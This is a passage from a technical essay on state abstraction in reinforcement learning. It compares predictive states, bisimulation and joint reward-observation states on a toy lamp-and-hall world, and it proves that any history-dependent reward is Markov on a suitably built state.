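and every factor is the same for merged histories, so the grouping is sufficient for all tests. The reverse fails, because a sufficient grouping need not be closed under extension. Imagine sorting the hall's histories by the lamp alone on odd-numbered steps, and by the lamp and the route on even-numbered ones. Each class predicts the lamp perfectly, but on an odd step the class doesn't tell the agent which class it will be in next.

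### From formal languages to causal states

The idea is older than reinforcement learning. In 1957 John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved a theorem about formal languages, which are sets of strings of symbols. They treated two strings as equivalent if adding the same ending to both always leaves both in the language or both outside it. A machine with finitely many states can recognise the language exactly when there are finitely many classes of equivalent strings, and the smallest such machine has one state per class. For example, a machine that recognises strings with an even number of 1s needs two states, because the only thing about the past that can matter later is whether the count so far is even or odd.

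Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, replaced the yes-or-no question of membership with probabilities. For a process that produces a stream of symbols, they put two pasts in the same "causal state" if both give the same distribution over futures. One can approach this grouping by sorting pasts first by the probabilities of the next symbol, then by those of the next two, and so on, where each stage can only split classes further. Shalizi and Crutchfield wanted to "let the process describe itself, on its own terms", with as few assumptions about its structure as possible.

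Causal states can hold information that no fixed stretch of recent history contains. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, describe a source of 0s and 1s in which every block of 1s has an even length. After an even number of 1s, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but after an odd number it has to be 1. An observer who remembers only the last ten symbols, and sees ten 1s, can't tell whether the count so far is even or odd. Two causal states, one for each case, are enough to keep track of this.

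Barnett and Crutchfield's main contribution was to extend causal states to systems with inputs. When the system is an agent's environment, the inputs are the agent's actions. Like predictive equivalence, their definition compares the future outputs of two pasts given the same future inputs. They prove closure under extension by the same division, with the same two cases. They also prove that causal states need the least memory of any grouping that predicts equally well, where memory means the entropy of the current state (roughly, the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify it). If a class in another grouping mixes pasts from several causal states, its forecast is an average of their different forecasts, which adds uncertainty. So another grouping can predict as well as the causal states only if each of its classes lies inside a single causal state, apart from pasts that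 have zero probability in total.

The condition about inputs is important for an agent because, as Barnett and Crutchfield point out, without it one would have to know how the inputs are chosen. For example, when the lamp is on, an agent in the hall pursuing the match reward waits if it came from the north and presses if it came from the south. An observer who wants to predict both the agent's actions and the lamp has to remember the route, because it affects what the agent does next. States built that way would contain the agent's preferences through its behaviour. If we instead predict what the lamp would do *if* the agent waited or pressed, the route is again unnecessary.

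### Tests, core tests and a small matrix

Littman, Sutton and Singh brought the idea into reinforcement learning in 2001. In *Predictive Representations of State*, they proposed that an agent's state could be a list of predictions for a few tests, as long as these determine the predictions for all other tests. The agent then needs no theory of hidden causes, because each prediction is about something it could try and observe.

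Singh, James and Rudary (2004), in *Predictive State Representations*, gave a cleaner derivation based on the system-dynamics matrix, which has a row for every history and a column for every test. Each entry is the prediction for that test after that history. The full matrix is infinite, but a finite part is enough for the lamp world. As before, the first action means "go north" at the fork and "wait" in the hall, and the second means "go south" at the fork and "press" in the hall.

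| History so far | First action, see on | First action, see off | Second action, see on | Second action, see off | First action, see on, then second action, see off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the fork | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| North, lamp on | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| South, lamp on | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| North, lamp off | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| South, lamp off | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two histories are predictively equivalent exactly when their rows are identical. The hall therefore has two predictive states, lamp on and lamp off. Longer histories add no states, because the latest lamp reading and the future actions determine every later reading. The fork's row differs from both, so the whole world has three predictive states. The agent leaves the fork's state at once and never returns. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026), which applies causal states to chains of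 magnetic spins, calls such a state "transient".

For tests of any length, the fork's row is also the average of the "on" row and the "off" row, because either action at the fork gives even odds of on and off, and so does either action in the hall when the lamp is equally likely to be in either position. The matrix therefore has three different rows, but only two are linearly independent, so its rank, which Singh and colleagues call the system's linear dimension, is 2.

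Core tests are a set of independent columns, as many as the rank, from which one can calculate all the others. Here we can take "first action, see on" and "second action, see on". If their predictions after some history are $x$ and $y$, the prediction for any test $t$ is

$$p(t \mid h) = x\, p(t \mid \text{on}) + y\, p(t \mid \text{off}).$$

The agent can use the pair $(x, y)$ as its state. It starts with $(0.5, 0.5)$ at the fork. If it goes north and finds the lamp on, it updates each entry using the division from the closure proof. The new $x$ is the probability of "first action, see on" twice in a row, divided by the probability of "first action, see on" once, or $0.5/0.5 = 1$. The new $y$ is $0/0.5 = 0$. The state is now $(1, 0)$, as it is after any other history that ends with the lamp on.

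It is easy to confuse the number of classes with the linear dimension. The first counts how many different lists of predictions can occur, and the second counts how many entries the list needs if all other predictions must be weighted sums of them. In a standard example from Littman and colleagues, an agent moves along a row of five positions that it can't see. The "float" action moves it left or right at random (at either end, it may stay put), and always shows 0. The "reset" action sends it to the far right, and shows 1 only if it was already there. The probability that a reset would show 1 depends on the number of floats since the last reset:

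$$1,\ 0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.375,\ 0.375,\ 0.3125,\ \dots$$

These numbers fall towards 0.2 without reaching it, so there are infinitely many predictive states, although the linear dimension is only 5. A record of the last k steps is not enough for exact predictions here, however large k is.

Littman and colleagues proved a general result that explains the 5. If an environment can be modeled with $n$ hidden states, at most $n$ core tests are enough, because the row for any history is an average of $n$ rows, one for each hidden state, weighted by the probability of being in that state. The converse is false, since Singh and colleagues cite a system of linear dimension 3 that no model with finitely many hidden states reproduces. Later work kept rank as the measure of size. For instance, *PAC Reinforcement Learning for Predictive State Representations* (2022) defines its models by the largest rank among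 such matrices, one for each time step.

Linear dimension can also overstate how many predictions an agent needs to keep. Singh and colleagues describe a ring of $k$ bits of which only one is visible, where the agent can rotate the ring either way or flip the visible bit. A linear model needs $2^k$ core tests (1,024 for ten bits), but $k+1$ predictions (11 for ten bits) are enough if they can be combined nonlinearly.

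None of this changes which histories are in the same state. The predictions for the core tests determine the predictions for all other tests, so two histories have the same core predictions exactly when they are predictively equivalent.

### Why the agent's aims don't enter

The matrix for the lamp world was built without using a reward. The hall has the same two predictive states under the zero, lamp, route and match rewards, because none of them changes the probability of any observation. Bisimulation gave a different grouping for each reward.

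These definitions mostly leave reward out because they were developed to study something else. Littman and colleagues write that they consider only predicting a system, not controlling it, and therefore don't designate a reward observation. Barnett and Crutchfield describe the fundamental assumption of their field as "only prediction matters", and they study communication channels, which have no goals. Nobody designed the definition to make preferences Markov, which is a good reason to trust it in a dispute about preferences.

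An agent's aims still affect how often it visits each state. This is why Barnett and Crutchfield's measure of memory depends on the inputs. For one of their channels, it is zero bits if every input is 1 and one bit if the inputs are fair coin tosses. In the hall, an agent that likes light soon has the lamp on permanently, while an agent that presses at random sees both lamp states equally often. If we measured the size of the state by its entropy, the first agent's world would seem simpler. But both agents have the same predictive states, so it is safer to compare the groupings than their entropies.

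In physics, a macrostate describes a system by a few quantities, such as pressure and temperature. Shalizi and Moore argue in *What Is a Macrostate?* that a macrostate is a fact about both the system and the physicist's ignorance. The choice of quantities depends on what the observer can measure and is interested in. Once these quantities are fixed, the coarsest grouping that predicts them is a fact about the system. Predictive states likewise depend on a set of actions and observations that someone has to choose.

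### Agents with limited memory

Predictive equivalence allows tests of any length, and no real agent could carry out all of them. Anthony Nixon's paper *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* limits the comparison to what a bounded agent could notice. It considers all controllers that run for $T$ steps and have at most $m$ memory settings, called nodes. At each step, the controller chooses an action based on its current node, then moves to a new node based on what it observes. These rules can vary with the time step, so the controller has a clock in addition to its nodes. A history contains only observations. Two histories of equal length are equivalent if, under every such controller, the remaining observations have the same distribution after both.

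Nixon proves that merging equivalent histories gives a smaller model that produces the same observation sequences, with the same probabilities, for every controller in the family. Among models built from histories this way, it has the fewest classes and is unique up to relabelling. In a second theorem, Nixon proves that every controller in the family has the same expected score in the small model as in the original, for any bounded score calculated from the complete record of observations and actions. The best achievable score is therefore the same too.

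The exact result doesn't cover rewards that depend on hidden facts the record doesn't determine. In the standard "tiger" problem, an agent listens for a tiger and then opens one of two doors. Opening the tiger's door carries a penalty of 100, so the reward depends on where the tiger is. For such rewards there is only a bound on the error, $L_R\,T\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference in predicted observations between merged histories and $L_R$ is the most that expected reward can change per unit of that difference. If two histories lead to exactly the same predicted observations but different expected rewards, no finite $L_R$ exists and the bound doesn't apply.

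In small test problems, the theorem held exactly, as expected, but planning with the merged model was no faster. On the ten-step tiger problem, merging reduced 2,047 histories to 1,024 classes, yet finding the best policy took about 20 minutes with the merged model and about a second without it. A cruder version of the method did speed up planning on some larger problems. The theorem is more useful for describing what a bounded agent can distinguish than for planning.

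The theorem can apply even when a score depends on something that the model has merged away. Suppose the agent passes a sign on its way to the hall, equally likely to be red or green, which has no effect on the lamp. The score is one point for each step with the lamp on if the sign was red, or with the lamp off if it was green. Suppose also that the controllers have only one node, so they have a clock but no memory and follow a timetable of actions. Under every timetable, the lamp behaves the same way after red as after green, so the model merges the two. The score is still a function of the complete record, as the theorem requires, and every timetable earns an average of half a point per step in the hall in both the original and the merged model.

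This works because whoever calculates the score at the end has the whole record, including the colour of the sign, which the merged class leaves out. When the lamp is on, an agent that keeps waiting will earn a point at every step if the sign was red and nothing if it was green, so the class doesn't determine how much the agent can still expect to earn. The theorem guarantees that the merged model ranks whole plans correctly from the start, but not that an agent partway through can tell from its class alone which continuation is better.

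Giving the controllers more memory changes which histories are grouped together. A controller with two nodes could remember the colour, and wait after red but press after green. The lamp readings would then differ between the two cases, so the histories would no longer be equivalent by Nixon's definition. Predictive equivalence would still merge them, because it compares what follows the *same* actions after both.

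## Where the two kinds of state agree and differ

The hall has two predictive states whatever the reward, but its bisimulation classes change with the reward. The two constructions might still be related. For instance, if predictive states were always finer than bisimulation classes, a planner could define its states without using the reward and lose nothing. A theorem by Ni and colleagues is easy to misread as a proof that predictive states are always finer.

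### What predicting observations implies

Ni and colleagues break the usual definitions into separate conditions on a rule that sorts histories into classes. Four of them matter here:

- Reward prediction: the class and the action fix the expected reward.
- Observation prediction: the class and the action fix the probability of each next observation.
- Updating: the class, the action and the next observation fix the next class. This is closure under extension.
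- Self-prediction: the class and the action fix the probability of each next class.

A "self-predictive abstraction" satisfies the conditions of reward prediction and self-prediction, so it is a bisimulation on histories. An "observation-predictive abstraction" satisfies the conditions of reward prediction, observation prediction and updating. One can prove that every observation-predictive abstraction is self-predictive, and that every self-predictive abstraction is $Q^*$-irrelevant.

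To prove the first part, let $c$ be the class of history $h$, and let $u(c,a,o)$ be the class that follows $c$ after action $a$ and observation $o$. Then

$$P(c' \mid h,a)=\sum_{o\,:\,u(c,a,o)=c'} P(o \mid c,a).$$

The right-hand side depends on $h$ only through $c$, so observation prediction and updating together imply self-prediction. The second part follows by the same induction that showed model-irrelevance implies $Q^\pi$-irrelevance, with histories replacing states and the maximum over actions replacing the average under the policy.

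The converse of each part is false. If we sort the hall's histories by route alone, the resulting classes perfectly predict the route reward and the next class, but not the lamp. In the earlier example of the two corridors, whose rooms differ only in the reward for the worse door, $Q^*$-irrelevance can merge situations that bisimulation keeps apart.

An observation-predictive abstraction must predict rewards as well as observations, and the theorem fails without that condition. Predictive states satisfy observation prediction and updating, and therefore self-prediction. But under the route reward, "north, lamp on" and "south, lamp on" belong to the same predictive state even though every action is worth 10 in the first and 0 in the second, so predicting observations perfectly doesn't even guarantee $Q^*$-irrelevance.

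*Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) includes a similar theorem, titled "Causal States are Bisimilar". Ni and colleagues classify its method as predicting both rewards and observations. For causal states that predict only observations, the route reward is again a counterexample.

The problem disappears if the agent always sees the full state of an ordinary Markov decision process. Ni and colleagues prove that, in this setting, any class from which one can recover the current state also satisfies the other conditions, including reward prediction. Predictive states fail only if the reward depends on something they discard, such as a past route that no longer affects what the agent will see.

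### Self-prediction without an anchor

Self-prediction is a very weak condition by itself. If we put all histories into one class, the next class is certain to be that same class, so the condition holds even though the class contains no information. This is why Dean and Givan's algorithm stops immediately if it starts from a single block.

Bisimulation comes from concurrency theory, the study of processes that run side by side, and has always needed something besides transitions by which to compare states. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) treats rewards as further "observables" that have to match. The grouping that merges no states is always a bisimulation. The groupings of interest lie between that one and the grouping that merges all states, and the choice of observables determines where.

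If the reward is the anchor, we get ordinary bisimulation. If the anchor is the latest observation, each class determines that observation, so self-prediction implies observation prediction. For example, the probability of seeing the lamp on next is the total probability of moving to a class in which the lamp is on. Optimal Q-values can also serve as the anchor, because together with self-prediction they determine the reward.

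Neural networks can move towards the single-class solution during training. Ni and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots using a learned state of 50 numbers. The agents learned to estimate values and to predict their own next state. When training could adjust both the prediction and its target, the learned states came to vary along far fewer than 50 independent directions, and the agents received less reward. Preventing training from adjusting the target reduced the problem. On a set of grid puzzles, however, this alone still lost some of the variation, and only a target that slowly followed the learned state preserved it.

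### Neither kind of state is finer than the other

The route reward is enough to show that predictive states and bisimulation classes are incomparable:

- "North, lamp on" and "north, lamp off" are bisimilar, since both pay 1 forever whatever the agent does. They are different predictive states, because the agent will see different things if it waits.
- "North, lamp on" and "south, lamp on" are the same predictive state, but they aren't bisimilar, because one pays 1 and the other pays 0.

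So each grouping merges a pair that the other separates, and neither is finer.

The lamp here is irrelevant but predictable noise. A more realistic case is a television playing behind a robot. The current frame helps to predict the next one, so predictive states must include the film, while bisimulation leaves it out if the robot's reward is unrelated to it. If the television shows only static, with each frame independent of the last, the current frame doesn't help to predict anything, so predictive states leave it out too.

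### When they agree

Let $R(h,a)$ be the expected reward for taking action $a$ after history $h$. The predictive states are at least as fine as the coarsest bisimulation exactly when all histories in the same predictive state have the same $R(h,a)$ for every action. If this condition holds, the predictive states satisfy reward prediction as well as observation prediction and updating. By the theorem, they are a bisimulation, so the coarsest bisimulation is at least as coarse. Conversely, histories in the same bisimulation class have the same expected reward for each action, so the same is true of any finer grouping.

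The condition always holds if the reward is a function $g$ of the action and the next observation, because then

$$R(h,a)=\sum_{o} p(ao \mid h)\, g(a,o),$$

and the predictive state fixes every probability in the sum.

A reward that depends on the *current* observation may violate the condition. For example, a light might be on or off at random at each step, independently of everything else. Whether it is on now doesn't help predict later observations, so the predictive state doesn't include it. But if the reward is 1 when the light is on and 0 when it is off, the expected reward for the current step depends on the light, so bisimulation has to distinguish the two cases.

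This disagreement is harmless. The agent can't change what it earns from a light it has already seen, and its later prospects are the same in both cases, so it should rank its options the same way. If the designer instead counted each payment as part of the reward for the action just before the flash, the reward would depend on the next observation and fit the formula above, and the disagreement would disappear. The match reward causes a more serious disagreement, because the best action depends on the route, which the predictive state leaves out.

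In the other direction, the coarsest bisimulation is at least as fine as the predictive states exactly when its classes determine the probability of every test. This holds, for example, when different observations give different rewards, because the class then determines the latest observation. The probability of a sequence of observations is then the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences of classes that would produce it. The two kinds of state are identical when the conditions for both directions hold, as they do in the hall under the lamp reward.

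Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, studied how often predictive states fail to determine the reward. They proved that there may be no function from predictive states to rewards. They also found the exact condition for a linear function, which planning methods for these models typically assume. A weighted sum of the core test predictions must equal the reward in every hidden state, with the same weights for all states.

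We list the hall's situations in the order north on, north off, south on, south off. The core tests from the system-dynamics matrix give the lists $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,0,1)$, whose weighted sums all have the form $(x,y,x,y)$. The lamp reward, $(1,0,1,0)$, fits this form, but the route reward, $(1,1,0,0)$, and the match reward, $(1,0,0,1)$, don't.

The predictive states can determine the reward even when the linear condition fails. At the fork, the two core predictions are $(0.5, 0.5)$ and the reward is 0. A weighted sum that gives 1 for lamp on and 0 for lamp off would give 0.5 at the fork. The lamp reward is therefore a function of the predictive state in the whole lamp world, but not a linear one.

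Baisero and Amato's main example is a corridor of five cells. The agent earns a reward for picking up a load at one end, if it isn't already carrying one, and for delivering it at the other. It sees only whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or in between. It could work out from its history whether it is carrying a load, but carrying a load doesn't affect its future observations, so the predictive state leaves this out. The closest linear reward pays 0.5 per step at either end, whether or not the agent is loaded. An agent that maximises this reward goes to one end and stays there. It earned an average of 0.6 on the real task, compared with 4.5 for the best policy and 1.2 for random actions.

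Of the 63 problems they checked, most from a standard repository, 8 failed the linear condition. They solved six of the eight, and in five of those the approximate reward led to a policy with a lower average return on the real task. Predictive states therefore determine the reward in most of the 63 problems. But researchers designed these problems as small test cases, so we can infer little from the proportion about what people or agents care about in general.

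### States that predict both

Baisero and Amato's solution was to predict rewards along with observations. For each test $t$ and each action $a$ that might follow it, they add the quantity

$$p(t \mid h)\,R(ht,a),$$

which is the probability that the test succeeds times the expected reward for the action after that. Two histories are in the same joint state if they agree on all these quantities and on the predictions for all tests.

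Joint states are closed under extension. Putting $ao$ in front of any test that follows $hao$ gives a test that follows $h$, so the division from the proof for predictive states also applies here. Joint states are also the coarsest observation-predictive abstraction in Ni and colleagues' sense. Any grouping that satisfies reward prediction, observation prediction and updating determines the predictions for the next reward and observation, then for the ones after that, and so on, so it can't merge histories from different joint states.

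The table shows the number of classes in the hall.

| Reward | Bisimulation | Predictive states | Joint states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | 1 | 2 (lamp on, lamp off) | 2 |
| Lamp reward | 2 (lamp on, lamp off) | 2 (lamp on, lamp off) | 2 |
| Route reward | 2 (north, south) | 2 (lamp on, lamp off) | 4 |
| Match reward | 2 (match, mismatch) | 2 (lamp on, lamp off) | 4 |

Combining the bisimulation class with the predictive state gives the joint state in each row, but not in every case. In the earlier example, the agent passes a red or green sign on the way to the hall, and the lamp gives reward when it is on after red or off after green. When the agent has seen the sign but not yet the lamp, both colours give the same predictions about the lamp. The two histories are also bisimilar, because neither gives reward yet and both lead to a rewarding situation with probability 1/2. But they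 are different joint states, since a lamp that is on will give reward after red and not after green. An agent that remembered only its bisimulation class and predictive state could not tell, on seeing the lamp, whether to press the switch.

The sign is also a counterexample to another proposition of Ni and colleagues, that self-prediction implies updating. The bisimulation classes predict their own successors correctly, but the class at the sign, followed by "lamp on", leads to different classes depending on the colour. This does not affect Ni and colleagues' theorem about the three kinds of abstraction, and they assume updating throughout the paper. But a bisimulation on histories, though it preserves the value of every action, may be too coarse for an agent that has to keep track of its state as it goes along.

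### Treating reward as an observation

A simpler way to include reward is to let the agent observe it. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, ask when data collected under a fixed policy can tell two models of an environment apart. Their models have no separate reward function. If the reward can take only finitely many values, they make it part of the observation:

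$$O = O_{\text{env}} \times R,$$

where $O_{\text{env}}$ is the set of ordinary observations and $R$ is the set of possible rewards.

This is convenient, but it turns a reward-free definition into a reward-inclusive one without changing its wording. Murjani and Patel call two models observationally equivalent if they assign the same probability to every sequence of observations, given the actions. If observations include reward, two models of the hall in which the lamp behaves identically are no longer equivalent when one rewards going north and the other rewards going south. Likewise, under the route reward, the hall has four predictive states instead of two if each observation pairs a lamp reading with a reward. We therefore have to check what a definition's observations contain to know whether it is reward-free.

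In the lamp world, the agent's history already determines every reward, so adding rewards to the observations gives the agent no new information and produces exactly the joint states in the table. In other environments, adding them can change the problem. If someone carries the sleeping agent to the hall by a randomly chosen route, then under the route reward the agent learns which way it came only if it can see its reward. Baisero and Amato object to the method for this reason, and because rewards are often available during training but not when the agent is in use. Their own construction predicts rewards without adding them to the history.

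### Features of interest and sequences of rewards

Some models fall between predicting everything the agent will see and predicting only its reward. In *Building Incomplete but Accurate Models*, Talvitie, Wolfe and Singh (2007) let the modeller choose some features of the observations. The model must predict sequences of these features correctly and should otherwise make as few distinctions as possible.

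Their example is a 3×3 grid in which the agent sees the number of its square but cares only whether it is in the right-hand column. It still has to distinguish the middle column from the left one, because a step east reaches the right-hand column from the middle but not from the left. It never needs to know its row, so three classes are enough. Unnecessary distinctions can greatly increase the linear dimension. Separating one corner from the rest of the left column raises it from 3 to 9, the same as for the full grid.

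Talvitie and colleagues proved that we can find the necessary distinctions in a system of linear dimension $n$ by checking only tests of at most $n$ steps and histories of fewer than $n^2$ steps, even though there are infinitely many tests and histories. For the full grid, that means tests of up to 9 steps and histories of up to 80.

The features may come from the reward or from somewhere else. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert and Littman, 2019) uses a similar grid that rewards the agent for entering the right-hand column, and it arrives at the same three classes. A modeller's definition is reward-inclusive if they pick out that column because of its reward, and reward-free if they pick it out because it is painted green. Both definitions give the same states, so we can't tell from the finished model whether the modeller consulted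 the agent's preferences.

Lehnert and Littman call a representation reward-predictive if it fixes the expected reward after every sequence of actions. Ni and colleagues prove that every bisimulation has this property. The converse is false, and Talvitie and colleagues give a counterexample. The chance of moving to a certain middle state is 0.2 from one starting state and 0.6 from another, so no bisimulation that separates the middle states can merge the two starting states. But the chance of ending in a particular final state is 0.3 from both. If only the final states matter, one can merge the two starting states and still predict everything of interest.

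Merging the states can't lead to a bad decision in that example because it has no actions, but it can when the agent has choices. Suppose two corridors each lead to a booth where the agent earns 1 for naming the upper face of a coin. The agent can see the coin in the first booth, but the coin is covered in the second. An answer chosen in advance has an expected reward of 0.5 in either booth, so the two corridors have the same expected reward after every fixed sequence of actions. But an agent that looks before answering always earns 1 in the first booth. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first corridor is worth 0.9 and the second is worth 0.45.

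Bisimulation distinguishes the corridors because they lead to different classes. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* gives a definition that fixes the problem by comparing joint sequences of rewards and classes, and refining the classes until they stop changing. The result is equivalent to bisimulation. Predictive states don't have this problem with observations, because each test specifies what the agent sees at every step and so covers anything the agent might react to.

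### Experiments with learned states

Experiments with neural networks usually compare representations by how much reward an agent collects with them. The designer supplies the reward, so these experiments measure how useful a representation is for a task, not whether an agent's preferences are state-based.

Ni and colleagues trained agents with the same basic learning algorithm. Some also learned to predict their own next state, some learned to predict the next observation, and some had nothing extra to predict. In one experiment, with 12 runs and 1.5 million training steps, the agents controlled four kinds of simulated robot whose sensor readings included between 16 and 256 irrelevant random numbers. As the number of irrelevant inputs grew, the agents that predicted observations got worse much faster than those that predicted their own next state. The agents with nothing extra to predict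 did worse than those that predicted observations, even though they didn't need to model the noise.

This experiment doesn't quite test the difference between predictive states and bisimulation. The random numbers were new at every step, so exact predictive states would leave them out, as bisimulation does. The disadvantage of predicting observations here probably comes from training a network on noisy targets, not from having to remember the noise.

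Their other main experiment used 20 grid puzzles in which the agent sees only nearby squares and gets a reward only if it succeeds. Each agent trained for 4 million steps, with at least nine runs per puzzle. Compared with agents that had nothing extra to predict, those that predicted their own next state did better on 8 puzzles, and those that predicted observations did better on 10. Predicting observations worked better than predicting the next state on 7. The puzzles have no noise. An agent may go a long time without reward, but it gets a new observation to learn from at every step. A finer state can therefore be easier to learn than a coarser one, even when the coarser one is enough for planning.

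*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* tests predictable noise. In its main benchmark, videos play behind a simulated robot while the robot's colour and the camera angle change. After 500,000 steps on each of six tasks, with five runs per task and videos the agents had not seen in training, the bisimulation method had an average return of 701. A version with the same architecture, trained to reconstruct the camera image instead, averaged 417, and DreamerV3, an established agent that also learns by reconstruction, averaged 277. The reconstruction version scored higher on one of the six tasks, a walking task, with 639 against 574. Reconstruction also requires more than prediction does, because the state has to contain the current image even where it doesn't help predict the next one.

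The paper also examined what the learned states contained. In two robot-arm tasks, the background was one of 88 indoor scenes and stayed the same throughout an episode, so it was perfectly predictable. For each camera frame, the researchers found the five frames from other episodes with the most similar learned states. In the cube-lifting task, 8% of these frames had the same background as the original frame under the bisimulation method, compared with 41% under DreamerV3. In the tap-turning task, the figures were 6% and 41%. The figure would be about 1% if the states were unrelated to the background, so the bisimulation method had removed most of the background information, but not all. The two agents performed about equally well on both tasks, although the bisimulation agent had less than a third as many learned parameters.

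In another task, where an arm has to reach a goal, the most similar states sometimes showed the arm and the goal rotated together. This rotation changes the camera image but not the problem, so a bisimulation can merge these states, while a state that predicts the image has to record the angle.

The agent discards information because its learned state has limited capacity. The training objective alone doesn't require this, since a state that kept the entire history would predict rewards and its own successors just as well. What the agent discards depends on the reward it trained with. Information that is irrelevant to one task may be essential to another, so the agent has to relearn its states whenever the reward changes.

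## Why a state built from preferences makes every preference Markov

Two histories have different joint states if they differ in any future observation or in any present or future reward. Any reward in any environment is therefore a function of the joint state, including all four rewards in the lamp world. This is convenient for a planner, but it means we learn nothing about an agent from the fact that its reward is a function of its joint state.

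### The theorem and its proof

Let $R(h,a)$ be any reward function of the history and action for which expected returns exist. It could pay for light, for a prime number of presses, or for something nobody would recognise as a goal. Merge $h$ and $h'$ if, for every test $t$ that can succeed after either of them,

$$p(t\mid h)=p(t\mid h') \quad\text{and}\quad R(ht,a)=R(h't,a)\ \text{ for every action } a.$$

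Here $ht$ is the history $h$ followed by the steps of $t$, and the tests include the empty test. We call the resulting classes joint states and write $\phi(h)$ for the class of $h$.

By the theorem, $\phi$ is closed under extension, a history's class and the action determine the probability of each next class, and some function $r$ satisfies $R(h,a)=r(\phi(h),a)$ for every history and action. Any preference that $R$ represents is therefore Markov relative to $\phi$.

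The claim about $r$ follows from the empty test. If $h$ and $h'$ are in the same class, then $R(h,a)=R(h',a)$, so we can let $r$ take this common value. We have already proved the other two claims: joint states are closed under extension, and because they also predict the next observation, they determine the probability of each next class. Every step of every history has the same reward as before, so every policy keeps its expected return and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

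The proof assumes nothing about what $R$ rewards, so it works for every $R$. For instance, it covers Shah's reward, which is 1 whenever the agent does what some chosen policy would do. Any policy is therefore optimal for a Markov reward on a suitably built state. For the robot that only twitches, the predictive states are already enough, because its reward is the same after every history. A robot that twitches only on prime-numbered steps needs a state that determines when the next prime-numbered step will come.

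### The match reward and the lamp reward become the same problem

The match reward is Markov on the four joint states and on the two coarser bisimulation classes, "match" (reward 1) and "mismatch" (reward 0), but not if the state is the lamp alone.

No observation reveals which class the agent is in. Someone who entered the hall late couldn't find out, however long they watched the lamp. The agent knows only because it remembers which way it went. After seeing the lamp once, it could keep track by counting its presses, without looking again.

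The lamp reward also divides the hall into two classes, "lamp on" and "lamp off", with rewards of 1 and 0. Under both rewards, waiting keeps the agent in its class, pressing moves it to the other one, and either route from the fork leads to each class half the time. If we rename "match" as "lamp on" and "mismatch" as "lamp off", the two decision processes are identical, with the same Q-values of 10, 9.1, 9 and 8.1. But one agent wants light, while the other wants the lamp to agree with an old choice that no longer affects anything it will see. The first preference depends on the past only through the lamp and the second doesn't, but we can't tell from the reduced models which is which.

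### How big the state can get

Under the theorem, the state may have to distinguish every history. Suppose we record a stay in the hall as a string of digits, starting with 1 for north or 2 for south, then appending 1 for each "lamp off" and 2 for each "lamp on". At each step, we read the string as the digits after the point in a base-3 fraction and give the agent that amount as its reward. Different histories give different fractions, so no two histories in the hall can share a class. After ten lamp readings, the 2,048 possible histories require 2,048 states.

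In this worst case, the reward is Markov, but the agent never visits the same state twice, so it loses the usual benefit of a Markov state. Hutter (2014) points out in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* that no history ever repeats, so the agent can't learn by counting how often each history leads to each outcome.

Many rewards require a state somewhere in between. If the agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it has pressed exactly as often as it has waited, the state must include the difference between the two counts. There are infinitely many possible differences, but many histories share each one.

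A reward machine is an automaton that reads events as they happen and determines how the next step is rewarded. According to *Reward Machines* (2020), a machine with a single state can express any reward that depends only on the latest state, action and next state. A machine with finitely many states can express a history-dependent reward if that reward depends only on which of a finite set of regular expressions the history matches. Regular expressions describe patterns that a finite automaton can check, such as "an even number of presses", but not "as many presses as waits".

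### Engineers build these states on purpose

Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, consider a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee, but only if someone asked for it earlier and hasn't been served yet. If the state records only current requests and deliveries, this reward isn't Markov. A robot that ignores this problem may learn to make coffee always or never, depending on how often people ask and how much effort it takes to make. The remedy is to add a variable to the state that records whether there is an unserved request. The robot can't sense this variable directly, but it can update it from its own history.

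Gaon and Brafman's robot doesn't know the rule for the reward in advance and has to learn which variable to add. One version of their method uses a classic algorithm called $L^*$, which learns a finite automaton by asking questions. It works roughly as follows:

1. Keep a list of sample histories and a list of possible endings. Treat two histories as equivalent if each ending earns a reward after both or after neither.
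2. Extend each sample history by one event. If the result isn't equivalent to any history on the list, add it. Repeat until every extension has an equivalent on the list.
3. Read off an automaton with one state per listed history, and use it until it makes a wrong prediction about reward.
4. Use the failed prediction to find a new history and a new ending that tell apart two cases the automaton had confused. Then return to step 2.

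Whenever the algorithm has to check whether a history earns a reward, the robot may need many attempts to produce that history. Meanwhile, it learns a policy over states that pair the original state with the automaton's current state. Gaon and Brafman proved that this policy converges to an optimal one with probability 1 if a finite automaton can describe the reward, the underlying learning method converges, and the robot keeps trying every action occasionally.

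Step 1 is Myhill and Nerode's equivalence, with "earns a reward" in place of "belongs to the language". It is also the reward half of the theorem's condition, checked on a growing sample of continuations. Gaon and Brafman say that adding variables can always make rewards Markov "except for pathological cases", but there are no exceptions if infinitely many states are allowed.

In *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, Hyde and Santos (2024) likewise turn non-Markov rewards into equivalent Markov ones by learning a reward machine. Earlier methods generally needed to be given a vocabulary of events, such as "coffee requested", but theirs learns the hidden triggers directly from data.

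### Reward as a change in utility

The theorem starts from a reward, but we can also start from preferences. The difference reward of Bowling and colleagues equals the change in utility at each step. It is a function of history, so the theorem applies to it. Every preference over finite histories that meets the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions is therefore Markov relative to the joint states of its difference reward.

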